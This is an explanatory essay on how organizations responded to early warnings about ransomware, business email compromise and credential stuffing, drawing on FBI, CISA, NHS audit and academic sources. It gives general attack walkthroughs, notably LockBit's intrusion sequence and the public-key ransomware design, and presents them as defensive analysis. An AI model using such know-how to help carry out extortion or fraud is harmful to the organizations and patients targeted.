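# Why organizations were slow to act on early warnings of ransomware, business email compromise and credential stuffing, and what that suggests about warnings on AI

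## What are these threats, and what counts as an early warning?

Ransomware, business email compromise and credential stuffing are three of the most common computer crimes against organizations. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The criminals often also threaten to publish stolen data. In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal uses a fake or hijacked email to persuade an employee to send money to the criminal's account. Credential stuffing is the automated testing of usernames and passwords stolen from one service on another service's login page.

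Researchers and government agencies described and warned about ransomware, business email compromise and credential stuffing years before most organizations had the matching defences in place. Some organizations ignored the warnings and others acted on them, but some warnings were too vague to act on, so whether a warning was ignored has to be checked case by case. These cases are relevant to AI because governments and AI companies now issue similar warnings about what AI systems can do.

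### How the attacks work

Attacks with LockBit, the most widely used ransomware in the world in 2022, follow the usual sequence. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the steps. The intruders get in through an internet-facing remote-access service or log in with a stolen password. They raise their privileges until they can change settings across the whole network, which lets them switch off antivirus software and delete the copies that Windows keeps of its own files. They spread from machine to machine and copy out the valuable data before they encrypt everything they can reach and leave a ransom note.

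The basic defence is to keep backups and install security fixes. In September 2020 CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, advised organizations to keep offline, encrypted backups and test them regularly. Intruders look for backups to delete, so an offline copy is safer, and testing shows whether the copy can be restored. CISA's advice, as SecurityWeek reported it, also included patching (installing the maker's fix for a known flaw) on every system that faces the internet. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed such a fix.

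Backups can restore files, but they don't stop a criminal who has copied the data from threatening to publish it. Some criminals now skip encryption and rely on that threat alone, according to CISA's 2023 *StopRansomware Guide*.

BEC may need no malicious software. The criminal breaks into the mailbox of a supplier or an executive, or sets up an almost identical address, and then emails someone who pays bills. The message contains an invoice or a note that the supplier has changed banks. A phone call can stop the fraud. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* page advises verifying payment requests in person or by phone, and confirming any change of account number with the person who asked for it. MOREnet's *Verify Before Trust*, a set of tips for finance staff, adds that the caller should use a number already known to be valid, since the one in the email may well be the criminal's.

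Credential stuffing works because people reuse passwords. OWASP's *Credential stuffing*, a reference page from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, describes an attacker who gets a list of usernames and passwords from a breach and runs software that tries each pair on many other sites. The attacker then drains the accounts that open or sells them. Unlike guessed passwords, every pair on the list was once somebody's real login. According to HHS's *Credential Stuffing* (2019), a briefing from the US health department, one of the tools cost $20 and 1 to 2% of attempts typically succeed, so a million stolen pairs open 10,000 to 20,000 accounts.

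Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, removes most of the value of a list of stolen passwords. A service can also check its users' passwords against known leaks and require anyone with a match to choose a new one. Spotting the attack as it happens is harder. In a survey that HHS relayed, 88% of 544 IT professionals agreed that fraudulent logins are difficult to tell from real ones. MFA can still fail, since criminals sometimes persuade victims by phone to reveal the second code.

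One kind of attack can also make another easier. A password that works on an employee's mailbox lets a BEC fraudster write from a genuine account. The intruders who hit Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel pipeline, with ransomware in 2021 got in with a reused password.

### Who does what

One person no longer has to do all of this. People can now carry out attacks that once took skill with tools and services bought from others. This change is called commoditization, and in ransomware it has led to a division of labour.

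Under ransomware-as-a-service, developers write the software, run the negotiation and payment sites, and supply both to other criminals, called affiliates, who break into the victims and share the ransom with the developers. In 2025 somebody hacked LockBit and published the database behind its management panel, which let Castaño and colleagues study the group's terms. They traced the ransom payments and found that 19 to 20% went to addresses the group kept, with the rest presumably going to the affiliate. (*Ransomware*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the affiliate's typical share as about 70%.) Joining LockBit's lowest tier cost $777, and 62 of the 75 accounts in the database carried the tag "newbie". The tier may not have sold well, since only 12 of the 2,338 Bitcoin addresses set up for the entry fee had received any money, although applicants could also pay in another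 currency.

Access brokers break into networks and sell access to them. According to Microsoft's *Ransomware as a service*, the price often includes a guaranteed administrator account. Someone auctioned access to Bangkok Airways' network a month before LockBit attacked the airline.

Other criminals sell stolen passwords cheaply. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, found that the median price of access to victims' online accounts was $5 on one market and $7 on another. Christin (2018), a computer scientist testifying to the US Congress, described specialists who split stolen data into lots for resale and others who sold related services, including "mules", who move the proceeds through their own accounts. Larger sums go through cryptocurrency services such as ChipMixer, which had laundered about $3 billion when police closed it in 2023.

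### How much could a criminal really buy?

By the late 2010s, industry reports often described cybercrime as something anyone could order online. *Plug and Prey* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob et al., 2018) tried to measure how true that was.

They used economics to decide where to look. One seller's version of a commodity is as good as another's, so the buyer doesn't need to know or trust the seller. Anonymous online markets such as Silk Road and AlphaBay suit such goods, because strangers make one-off purchases there while the market holds the payment and publishes reviews. If the parts of an attack had become commodities, they should appear on those markets.

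The team collected listings from eight markets between 2011 and 2017 and excluded drugs, which make up most of the trade. That left about 44,000 listings. They labelled 1,500 by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into ten components that a criminal business might want to buy, such as malware, hosting and "cash-out" (ways to turn stolen data into money), plus several kinds of retail goods. The classifier's precision and recall were both a little above 75%. They estimated sales by counting buyers' reviews, which gives a minimum.

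Sales of components came to a little over $8 million over the whole period, and cash-out accounted for about 93% of that. The malware category, which included ransomware, brought in less than $58,000. Remote-access tools, botnets and malicious phone apps had their own categories, all of them small. Hosting had 20 listings, and the team found no offers for three other components, including customer support for victims. Sales grew, but van Wegberg and colleagues saw no rapid push toward commoditization, which they called "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed". They also pointed to a mismatch between this small trade and the FBI's estimate that ransomware took in over $1 billion in 2016. If newcomers could assemble a ransomware business from purchased parts, the trade in parts seems surprisingly small.

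Part of the answer is a limitation that the 2018 study acknowledged. Anonymous markets are a poor place to sell subscriptions or run affiliate programmes, and ransomware-as-a-service is an affiliate programme. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) dates the first reports of it to 2016 and its wide spread to 2019, two years after the 2018 study's data end. In the paper's collection of ransom payments, 16 ransomware-as-a-service groups had earned $95.7 million and the other 71 actors $5.5 million. The paper calls the latter "commodity ransomware", meaning the older, self-built kind that criminals sent out indiscriminately. The collection is more complete for some groups than for others, and NetWalker may be overrepresented. Without NetWalker, the service groups still earned about twelve times as much as the other actors.

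Measurements of other venues are closer to the 2018 result. *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* (Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán, 2021) examined 11 years of posts on Hack Forums, a large public hacking site. It found 9 of the 28 criminal services it looked for and no sign of growth, though at least half of the offers sent buyers to a private chat, where any later dealings could not be counted. *Go See a Specialist* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020) found that the vendor's identity predicted sales better than the product's features did, which is unusual for a commodity. The newest count, *A Bulletproof Business* (Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric, 2026), covers 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal communities on the messaging app Telegram between January 2023 and March 2025. Its classifier marked about 19% of the messages as advertising hosting,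 bulk email, remote access or similar services, and one community accounted for half of those. Advertisements measure supply rather than sales, and the 19% figure is little evidence about growth.

So criminals did become able to buy their way into ransomware, but mostly by joining a supplier's programme and much less by buying the components separately on an open market. This matters for judging the people who received the warnings. The best measurement available in 2018 supported a security manager who doubted that just anyone could buy a ransomware attack, but within a year or so her doubt was out of date.

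### Three kinds of warning

People use "early warning" for very different kinds of messages. One kind is the forecast warning, a statement that an attack is possible or likely, made before the attack is common. In 1996, for example, two cryptographers published a design for malicious software that locks files with a key only the attacker holds.

A trend warning is a statement that an attack is already happening to others and growing. One example is the FBI's public notice *Business E-mail Compromise: The 3.1 Billion Dollar Scam* (2016), which updated two notices from 2015.

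A direct notification is a message telling a named organization that it is exposed or under attack. The HHS briefing describes a notification service for the health sector, in which the department contacts victims and potential victims about break-ins, vulnerable equipment and stolen patient data. Such a message could report an event like the auction of access to Bangkok Airways.

The kinds of warning differ in how much the reader still has to judge. Someone who reads a forecast has to judge whether the attack will ever come, and when. Someone who reads a trend warning has to judge whether their own organization resembles the victims. An accurate direct notification settles that question. Trend warnings and direct notifications both draw on threat intelligence, information about attackers and their methods that is gathered and shared so that defenders can act on it.

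### From warning to action

A warning of any kind has to pass seven steps before it protects anybody.

1. Sent. Someone who knows about the threat has to tell those who could do something about it.
2. Received. The message has to reach a person with some responsibility for the problem. Relays help here: WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, passed on the FBI's 2022 notice about BEC. CISA's 2020 guide urged organizations to join bodies of this kind.
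3. Believed. The notice that WaterISAC relayed included a 65% rise in "exposed" losses, a figure that counts attempted thefts along with successful ones. A sceptical finance director might discount it.
4. Judged relevant. In 2016 the FBI defined BEC as a scam on businesses that work with foreign suppliers or regularly pay by wire transfer. A school district could have read that as somebody else's problem. The definition in the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) covers individuals as well as businesses.
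5. Funded. CISA asked organizations to apply its advice as far as their resources allowed, which hands the decision to whoever controls the budget.
6. Carried out. Staff have to install the thing, or follow the new rule even when a supplier is in a hurry.
7. Checked. Somebody confirms that the defence works, for instance by restoring a backup.

Whichever step a warning fails at, outsiders see an organization hit by a threat it had supposedly heard about. But the causes and remedies differ greatly between steps, so the following sections identify the step where each failure occurred.

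The response gap is the time between a warning and the adoption of the recommended defence. Both dates are hard to determine.

The length of the delay depends partly on which warning is counted as the first. Counting from the 1996 design makes the gap between warning and action on ransomware roughly two decades longer than counting from the first reports of ransomware-as-a-service. Even the date an attack first appeared is uncertain. An HHS briefing dates credential stuffing to 2014 but also mentions that one of the main tools for it had a Twitter account in July 2013, and OWASP lists a case at Dropbox under 2012.

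The end of the gap is hard to date because the recommended defences keep changing. An organization that had tested, offline backups by 2021 had done the main thing CISA asked for in 2020. The 2023 guide also dealt with criminals who only steal data, and in October of that year CISA (2023) and its partners revised it again, adding advice on hardening the Windows file-sharing protocol through which WannaCry had spread six years earlier. Organizations also adopt defences piecemeal. If a company requires MFA for email but forgets an old remote-access account, it is not obvious whether its gap has closed. Outsiders can seldom check, since victims disclose little. The EU's cybersecurity agency studied 623 ransomware incidents and found no account of how the attackers had got in for 594 of them.

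## How long was ransomware foreseen before organizations prepared for it?

The first widely known attempt at extortion by computer program came in December 1989, more than 27 years before WannaCry reached England's hospitals in May 2017. But WannaCry came only three and a half years after the US government's alert about CryptoLocker, an early example of modern ransomware. Between 1989 and 2017 there were a published design for ransomware, a few clumsy attacks and several notices that organizations had some reason to put aside.

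### The AIDS disk

In December 1989 somebody in London posted thousands of floppy disks to computer users in Europe, Africa and elsewhere. London police put the number at 10,000 or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus*. The recipients included subscribers to a British computer magazine and delegates to a congress on AIDS. The disk contained a questionnaire for estimating one's risk of catching the disease.

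The questionnaire worked, but the disk also contained a Trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. The installer put a hidden program on the hard disk that counted how often the computer started. After about 90 starts, the program scrambled the names of the user's files, hid the files and displayed a notice that a software lease had expired. The user had to send money to a post office box in Panama to renew it.

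Jim Bates, a British programmer, took the program apart for Virus Bulletin (1990), a specialist newsletter on computer viruses. He found that it left the contents of the files alone but replaced the characters of each file name using tables stored in the program itself. Anyone who extracted the tables could reverse the process. Bates wrote one program to remove the Trojan and another to restore the names, and the removal program was soon available free in more than 90 countries. By March the police had arrested Joseph Popp, an American, on blackmail charges, Virus Bulletin reported.

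The newsletter's editor was surprised at how many businesses had no working rule against running unsolicited disks that came in the post. He expected many people to treat unsolicited software with extreme caution in future. Twenty-four years later, CryptoLocker spread mainly through attachments to fake delivery notices.

### A design without the weakness

In *Cryptovirology* (1996), Adam Young, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and Moti Yung, a cryptographer at IBM, worked out how an extortionist could avoid the mistake in the AIDS disk. They started from the fact that a virus has to sit on the victim's machine, where the victim can take it apart and find anything it contains.

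They considered which keys a virus could carry. If it carries a secret key, the victim can read the key and undo the damage. Public-key cryptography gives the attacker a way around this, because it uses a pair of matched keys and only the private key can unlock what the public key has locked. A virus that carries both keys has the same weakness as the AIDS disk. A virus that carries only the public key can lock the files, but nobody can unlock them from what is on the machine. The virus writer keeps the private key and can sell it to the victim.

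Young and Yung also proved that this advantage depends entirely on the victim's limited computing power. A victim with unlimited computing power could reverse any damage that the virus writer could. Ordinary victims can't, because calculating the private key from the public one would take them far too long.

If every victim needed the same private key, the first to pay could publish it for the rest. To prevent this, the virus in the improved design makes a new random key on each machine, locks the files with it, and then locks that key with the virus writer's public key. A victim who pays sends in the locked key and gets it back unlocked, but it opens nobody else's files. Young and Yung built a working version for the Macintosh and tested it under containment.

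All of this depends on the victim having no fresh backup, a condition the paper repeats throughout. A victim with a fresh backup can clean the machine and reload the files.

Their advice on defence, however, gave backups only half a sentence, as a rough substitute for a more elaborate scheme in which networked computers repair one another. They recommended ordinary antivirus tools but put the most weight on auditing which programs use cryptographic tools, which they called "perhaps the major issue that needs to be learned". They even suspected that building strong encryption into operating systems could make computers less safe. Operating systems got strong encryption anyway, and ordinary programs now use it constantly, so such an audit flags a great deal of innocent activity. An administrator who followed the paper's emphasis in 1996 would have put most of the effort into auditing, the less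 useful of its two main suggestions.

### How people received it

The fullest account of how the idea was received is a 2017 essay by its inventors, Young and Yung, in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, subtitled *The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware*. They recalled that the 1996 conference audience found the idea innovative and somewhat vulgar. At later lectures, some listeners agreed that the threat was real, but others said that the attack gave a criminal nothing more than deleting the hard drive would, or that no victim would ever pay. Young and Yung complained that security companies were reluctant to describe the attack in detail or discuss countermeasures.

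They have an interest in saying their warning was neglected, since that account also shows they were right. One part of their account can be checked. They described a "scathing" review of their 2004 book by an expert on viruses, quoted his verdict that it was of "little practical use", and equated this with telling the public not to worry about ransomware. They seem to have meant a review by Robert Slade, who wrote a guide to computer viruses. Slade (2004), in *"Malicious Cryptography", Adam L. Young/Moti Yung*, wrote that the book had "some interesting points that should be examined, but little of practical use". Much of his irritation was with the prose, the private jargon and the examples from science fiction. He also objected that the book spent more effort on building malicious software than on defending against it, which is a fair complaint about a book meant as a warning.

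Slade found the extortion scheme academically interesting but thought that "a few practical details" might need working out. He doubted that virus writers would get the cryptography right, because he had seen many bugs in almost twenty years of studying their work. He was largely correct for the next few years. Times Higher Education's *It takes a cryptovirus to fight one* (2004) was warmer and called the same book "captivating".

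So the forecast reached specialists, and some of them believed it. Young and Yung's essay contains much less information about whether it ever reached the people who ran computers in hospitals or factories. Of the seven steps from warning to action, most organizations probably never reached the one where they would decide whether to believe the forecast.

### From the first real cases to the official alerts

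In May 2005 researchers at Websense, a security company, found that a program had encrypted documents, photographs and spreadsheets at one of their corporate customers. The attacker asked for $200. Slides from Bern University of Applied Sciences describe a 2005 program, known as PGPCoder or GpCode, that worked the same way and demanded the same ransom.

CBS News' *Hackers Hold Documents Hostage* reported that the FBI thought the scheme was isolated. It also reported that Joe Stewart, a researcher at the security company LURHQ who had unlocked the files without paying, worried that improved versions would be harder to defeat. SANS (2005), which trains security professionals, warned its readers that enhanced versions threatened large numbers of users. Others doubted that the extortion could succeed, according to the Associated Press' *New Threat Hacks Computer, Then Holds Files for Ransom*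 (2005). In *Holding Computer Files Hostage*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) wrote that people had predicted this for years, and he described a better version of the attack that was essentially the 1996 design.

The first official forecast followed within a year. The FBI's *Malicious Software Being Used in Extortion Scheme* (2006) described Cryzip, a program that locked files and demanded $300 for the password. The FBI relayed LURHQ's judgement that the attack did not seem widespread but "may be indicative of a future trend", and told readers to keep copies of important files on external media. This was a good warning, because it came seven years early, hedged accurately and named the right defence. But the FBI addressed it to consumers, so IT managers at many organizations probably didn't think it was relevant to them.

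By 2012 there was evidence that some victims would pay. Symantec, an antivirus company, studied a criminal server that had taken control of 5,700 computers in one day, and estimated that about 2.9% of the victims paid. The sceptics were right about most victims, but at an average of $200 each, those who paid would have brought in over $33,000 a day. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, thought that profits like these had probably led criminals to produce more variants.

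CryptoLocker was the most prominent of the new ransomware programs. US-CERT's *CryptoLocker Ransomware Infections*, first issued on 5 November 2013, described a program that used public-key encryption and kept the private key on a server out of the victim's reach. Young and Yung had published the same principle 17 years before. Virus Bulletin's *NCA issues alert on CryptoLocker ransomware* (2013) reported that Britain's National Crime Agency issued its own alert about ten days after US-CERT's.

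In its alert, US-CERT told readers to store their backups offline, a step missing from the earlier advice. CryptoLocker could encrypt files on shared network drives, USB drives, external hard drives and some cloud storage. A backup on a drive that stayed plugged in might therefore be lost along with everything else, even though it would have satisfied the FBI's 2006 advice. Seven years after the alert, CISA was still giving nearly the same advice as US-CERT.

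The early trend warnings reported small numbers. The FBI's *Criminals Continue to Defraud and Extort Funds from Victims Using CryptoWall Ransomware* (2015) counted 992 complaints over about 14 months about the most significant ransomware then in circulation, with losses of more than $18 million. That is around $18,000 per complaint, although the typical ransom was between $200 and $10,000, so much of the cost must have come from other losses, such as lost work, IT services and legal fees. A manager reading this in 2015 could reasonably have thought an attack in any one year very unlikely. It would have been harder to justify having no offline backup, since the FBI said that ransomware would have "limited impact" with one in place.

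### What was missing in 1996

From the AIDS disk onward, ransomware criminals needed to lock files so that only they could unlock them, and to collect the money without getting caught. Young and Yung solved the first problem in 1996, but the second was not solved until about 2013.

| Date | Program | Payment demanded | Way out without paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | AIDS disk | Money sent to a post office box in Panama | Free recovery program |
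| 1996 | Young and Yung's design (never released) | A ransom agreed by telephone | Backup |
| 2005 | The program Websense found | $200 wired to an internet bank account | A researcher unlocked the files |
| 2006 | Cryzip | $300 through E-gold, an early digital currency | Backup |
| 2013 | CryptoLocker | $300, later about $1,000, by prepaid voucher or Bitcoin | Offline backup |
| 2014–15 | CryptoWall | $200 to $10,000, usually in Bitcoin | Offline backup |

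In 2005, experts recognized that collecting payment was a problem for ransomware attackers. Stewart told reporters that the attacker had "to send the money somewhere" and that bank transfers are easy to trace. Schneier thought that receiving the ransom was the hardest step in the scheme and the one most likely to get the attacker caught.

In 1996, Young and Yung had a partial answer to how a criminal could collect a ransom without meeting the victim. They noted that the victim could post the locked key on a public bulletin board, encrypted so that only the virus writer could read it. That method works for information, so in one version of their attack the criminal demands a valuable file instead of money. They thought the attack could cost victims actual dollars "if electronic money is implemented". Even then, they pictured the virus seizing electronic cash stored on the victim's computer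 and holding all of it until the owner gave up half. Their 2017 essay presents this as what now happens with Bitcoin. That gives the 1996 paper too much credit, because the electronic money there is mainly what the virus holds for ransom. Still, they had recognized that electronic money was missing and made their forecast conditional on it.

Bitcoin arrived in 2009. By 2015 the FBI was reporting that criminals preferred it because it was fast, easy to use and decentralized, and gave them a sense of greater anonymity.

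Early attackers lacked an easy way to reach victims as well as a good way to collect payment. Young and Yung recalled that around 1995 many people hadn't heard of the internet, and that the typical home computer connected to it only now and then, over a telephone line. The sender of the AIDS disk had to distribute it by mail.

Nobody could have known in 1996 when ransomware would become a serious threat, and a board that declined to spend money specifically on it would have been right for well over a decade. But organizations didn't need to believe in the threat to have the main defence against it. One that kept backups in case of a fire or disk failure already had most of the protection it needed against the 1996 design, and after 2013 it only had to make sure that a copy stayed offline. November 2013 is therefore a more useful date from which to measure organizations' delay, because an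 official alert that month described an attack in progress and gave specific instructions. The years before that are better evidence about the forecasters' foresight than about anybody's negligence.

### WannaCry and the NHS

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, beginning on 12 May 2017. It hit the National Health Service (NHS) in England hard, although the NHS was not a specific target. The best account of what the NHS knew beforehand is *Investigation* (2018) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The report first came out in October 2017, and the office corrected the number of affected hospitals in April 2018.

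English hospitals belong to trusts, local bodies that run their own computers. The Department of Health was responsible for cyber-security nationally but left the trusts and other local organizations to manage it. The warnings came from several sources.

In 2014 the Department and the Cabinet Office wrote to trusts about Windows XP, an old operating system that Microsoft was ending support for. They offered help until April 2015 and told trusts that they needed "robust plans" to move to something newer. On the day of the attack, about 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran XP. Some of these were MRI scanners and similar machines that only the manufacturers could update, and NHS officials told the auditors that the manufacturers' support was often poor. Trusts could have cut such machines off from the rest of the network, though this would have made them less convenient to use.

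In July 2016 two reviews requested by the Health Secretary warned that cyber attacks could expose patients' information and cut doctors off from medical records. The reviewers wanted every health organization to show that it was improving its security. The Department published its formal response in July 2017, a year after the reviews and two months after WannaCry. It had other work under way in the meantime, including £50 million for central security services since 2015.

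Malicious software had also hit two of the trusts a few months before WannaCry infected them. In October 2016 ransomware disrupted a trust in northern Lincolnshire for four days and forced it to cancel 2,800 appointments. In January 2017 Barts Health, one of the largest trusts in the country, had to shut down its file-sharing system because of a different kind of malicious software.

The most specific warnings came last. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry would exploit. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. WannaCry struck eight weeks after the first alert and two weeks after the second.

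| | Organizations in England |
|---|---|
| Trusts infected and locked out of devices | 34 (25 of them acute hospital trusts) |
| Trusts disrupted but not infected | 46 |
| All trusts affected | at least 80 of 236 |
| GP practices infected | 595 |
| Other NHS organizations infected | 8 |

Five acute trusts had to send ambulances elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at more than 19,000. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a kill switch in the program that evening and stopped it from locking more machines.

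Many of the 46 trusts that escaped infection were disrupted because they shut down email and other systems as a precaution, having received no central advice in time. The Department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally, and for some hours it wasn't clear who was in charge. Staff at infected hospitals kept in touch over WhatsApp.

Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and lacked only the fix. If NHS trusts had fully followed the 2014 letter on old computers but ignored the 2017 alerts, most of the same infections would still have happened. Trusts could also have protected themselves, with or without the fix, by setting their internet firewalls properly. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, called the incident "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic good practice could have prevented.

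The national bodies had sent warnings but left out the last step from warning to action, which was checking whether trusts had followed the advice. Before 12 May the Department had no formal way to find out whether a trust had acted on an alert, and it didn't know whether trusts listed cyber-security among their risks. NHS Digital inspected only trusts that wanted an inspection. It had inspected 88 of the 236, and none had passed, but it could not order them to fix what it found. NHS Improvement and the Care Quality Commission could compel trusts to improve, but neither was mainly concerned with computers.

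A request for confirmation turned out to be easy to add. On the day of the attack, NHS England and NHS Digital asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the fix or dealt with the infection. By Sunday evening 3,486 GP practices, or 44%, had the necessary fixes in place. Fear of an attack already on the news clearly prompted some of this response, so it doesn't show how trusts would have answered the same request in March.

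NHS Digital concluded in its own review that organizations with relatively mature security generally followed its alerts and guidance, while vulnerable ones took no action. Trusts in general did not see cyber-security as a risk to patients, and they overestimated how ready they were. NHS Digital attributed this to a lack of understanding rather than neglect. It had sent the alerts itself and may not have been impartial, but its explanation is consistent with which organizations acted. A trust needs somebody who can read an alert and tell that it is urgent, and a trust with such a person is probably better prepared to begin with. NHS Digital also issued 39 alerts between March and May 2017, and a small IT team had to notice that these two mattered most.

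The auditors saw no clear relationship between poor leadership and infection. Inspectors had rated 4 of the 34 infected trusts (12%) "inadequate" for leadership, against 7% of the others. This evidence is thin, because the inspectors hadn't asked about cyber-security when they judged leadership. Infection was more clearly related to size, as 23 of the 34 infected trusts had more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to look after, and WannaCry spread by itself through large Windows networks.

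Luck also affected which trusts were infected. Of the 34 that were, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England. NHS England believed this was because WannaCry reached those regions earlier in the day, before the researcher found the kill switch. All 88 inspected trusts had failed, so at least 54 trusts with known weaknesses were not locked out of anything. The list of victims is therefore a poor guide to which trusts had ignored the warnings, and the number that had was almost certainly higher than 34.

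In its reply to the 2016 reviews, the Department told local bodies to replace or actively manage their unsupported software by April 2018, three years after the date in the original letter.

### Ransomware since WannaCry

WannaCry spread to any computer it could reach, but the criminals who came after it chose their victims. The FBI reported in *High-Impact Ransomware Attacks Threaten U.S. Businesses And Organizations* (October 2019) that indiscriminate campaigns had declined sharply since early 2018 while losses had risen significantly. For example, the operators of Ryuk ransomware had attacked more than 100 businesses since about August 2018, concentrating on those with high revenue and demanding up to $5 million, according to the American Hospital Association's *FBI Alert TLP White* (2019). Ransomware-as-a-service also spread during these years. A hospital that had learned from WannaCry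 to install security updates now faced intruders who might log in with a stolen password and delete the backups before encrypting its files. In 2021 such an attack brought down much of the computer network of Ireland's health service.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, put reported losses from all cybercrime above $20 billion in 2025, the latest full year with figures. Ransomware accounted for more than 3,600 complaints and only $32.3 million of the losses, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). It isn't among the FBI's ten costliest types of crime, the tenth of which, credit card and check fraud, accounted for $282 million. Yet organizations in all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure reported ransomware attacks in 2025, and the FBI (2025) had called ransomware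 the most pervasive threat to those sectors in 2024.

The loss figure greatly understates the damage. It leaves out victims who never complained to the FBI, and their number is unknown. It also averages only about $9,000 per complaint, half the figure for CryptoWall a decade earlier, although ransoms have grown enormously since then. Many victims must be reporting a small loss or none, perhaps because they file the complaint before they know what the recovery will cost.

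Payments are easier to count because they leave a public record in the cryptocurrency's ledger. Chainalysis, a company that traces them, found about $820 million in ransomware payments worldwide in 2025, roughly 25 times the losses reported to the FBI. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* (2026) reported that the total fell 8% from 2024, the second yearly fall in a row, although the number of attacks criminals claimed rose by about 50%. But the median payment rose by 368%, as Bashir (2026) reported for the news site BeInCrypto. According to TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*, victims paid only 28% of the ransoms, a record low, which Chainalysis attributed partly to better incident response.

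Chainalysis's totals include only the payments it has linked to ransomware groups, and it has already revised its total for 2024. The number of attacks comes partly from the criminals, who have an interest in exaggerating it. Payment totals also leave out an attack's other costs. When the National Audit Office reported, the NHS had not calculated what WannaCry had cost it in cancelled appointments, overtime and repairs. As far as the Department of Health knows, no NHS organization paid the ransom, so payment totals would include none of these costs.

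## Why did business email compromise keep growing after the FBI's warnings?

In January 2015 the FBI published a notice that counted the victims of business email compromise (BEC) so far and advised companies to check payment requests by phone. Victims still reported losing about $3.05 billion to BEC in 2025, more than to any other crime except investment fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Doubt about whether the attack would ever happen may explain why people who read Young and Yung's warning about ransomware in 1996 were slow to act, but it can't explain the slowness of companies that read about BEC in 2015.

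### What the FBI told companies

In its January 2015 notice, the FBI renamed the "Man-in-the-E-mail" scam "business email compromise", partly to stress that businesses were the targets. It had started counting cases in October 2013. By 1 December 2014 its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, had heard from 2,126 victims who had lost about $215 million. The FBI expected "with high confidence" that both numbers would keep rising.

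An FBI warning described fake requests from suppliers and executives, as well as a version in which the criminal takes over an employee's mailbox and sends invoices to that person's business contacts. The emails were well written and asked for sums in line with the company's normal payments. Some arrived while the impersonated executive was travelling.

The FBI updated the notice many times. All the totals below start in October 2013.

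| FBI notice | Total runs to | Exposed losses, all sources | IC3 complaints alone | Advice on checking a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | December 2014 | not given | $215 million | "Establish other communication channels, such as telephone calls" |
| August 2015 | August 2015 | $1.2 billion | $799 million | Phone, using "previously known numbers" |
| June 2016 | May 2016 | $3.1 billion | $1.05 billion | Same as August 2015 |
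| May 2017 | December 2016 | $5.3 billion | $2.2 billion | Same as August 2015 |
| July 2018 | May 2018 | $12.5 billion | $3.6 billion | Verify every change of payment type or location; agree on code phrases |
| September 2019 | July 2019 | $26.2 billion | $11.2 billion | Verify account changes through "secondary channels or two-factor authentication" |
| September 2024 | December 2023 | $55.5 billion | $21.7 billion | Almost word for word as in 2019 |

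The FBI's core advice stayed the same for nine years but became less precise. In August 2015 the FBI told companies to phone a number they already had. It repeated this instruction in 2016 and in *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam* (2017), but the later notices in the table omit it. Someone who read only the 2024 advice could phone the number in the email's signature and believe they had followed the advice.

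The omission came at a bad time, because criminals had started to use the phone. The FBI's July 2018 notice, *Business E-mail Compromise The 12 Billion Dollar Scam*, includes reports from victims who couldn't tell the criminals' calls from real ones. Voice cloning has since made this harder. An incoming call proves very little, so it matters who places the call and where they got the number.

The useful advice was also easy to miss. The FBI's June 2016 list had fifteen items. The two most relevant to a fake supplier were a second sign-off on changed payment details and a call to a known number, but they came twelfth and thirteenth, after tips such as deleting spam. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* had a better list. Three of its six items were to phone whoever asked for the payment, verify changes to bank details and consider requiring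 two people to approve a transfer.

Meanwhile, criminals kept finding new people to deceive. In early 2016 they began asking personnel departments for employees' tax forms, and some companies that had recognized the fake payment requests fell for this. Complaints from title companies, which handle the paperwork and money in American property sales, rose 480% that year. Later, criminals posed as employees and emailed payroll offices to ask that their wages be paid into a new account. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* counted 1,053 complaints about this between January 2018 and June 2019, with an average loss of $7,904. A payroll clerk could have heard about fake chief executives without connecting them with a colleague's request about wages, although phoning the supposed sender would have exposed both scams.

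### How much of the growth was real?

The multibillion-dollar figures in the FBI's titles are running totals, so they could only go up. Since August 2015 the FBI has reported them as "exposed" losses, which include failed attempts. Most of the totals also combine IC3 complaints with reports from foreign police and, from 2016, banks.

The FBI's inflated growth rates made matters worse. In June 2016 the FBI announced a 1,300% increase in exposed losses since January 2015, but it had compared a new total from all sources with an old total from IC3 complaints alone. Using only IC3 complaints for both, the increase is about 390%. The 2,370% increase in the FBI's 2017 notice has the same error, and the corrected figure is about 930%. Even the corrected figures may be too high, since the January 2015 notice referred only to "dollar loss", which may not have included attempts.

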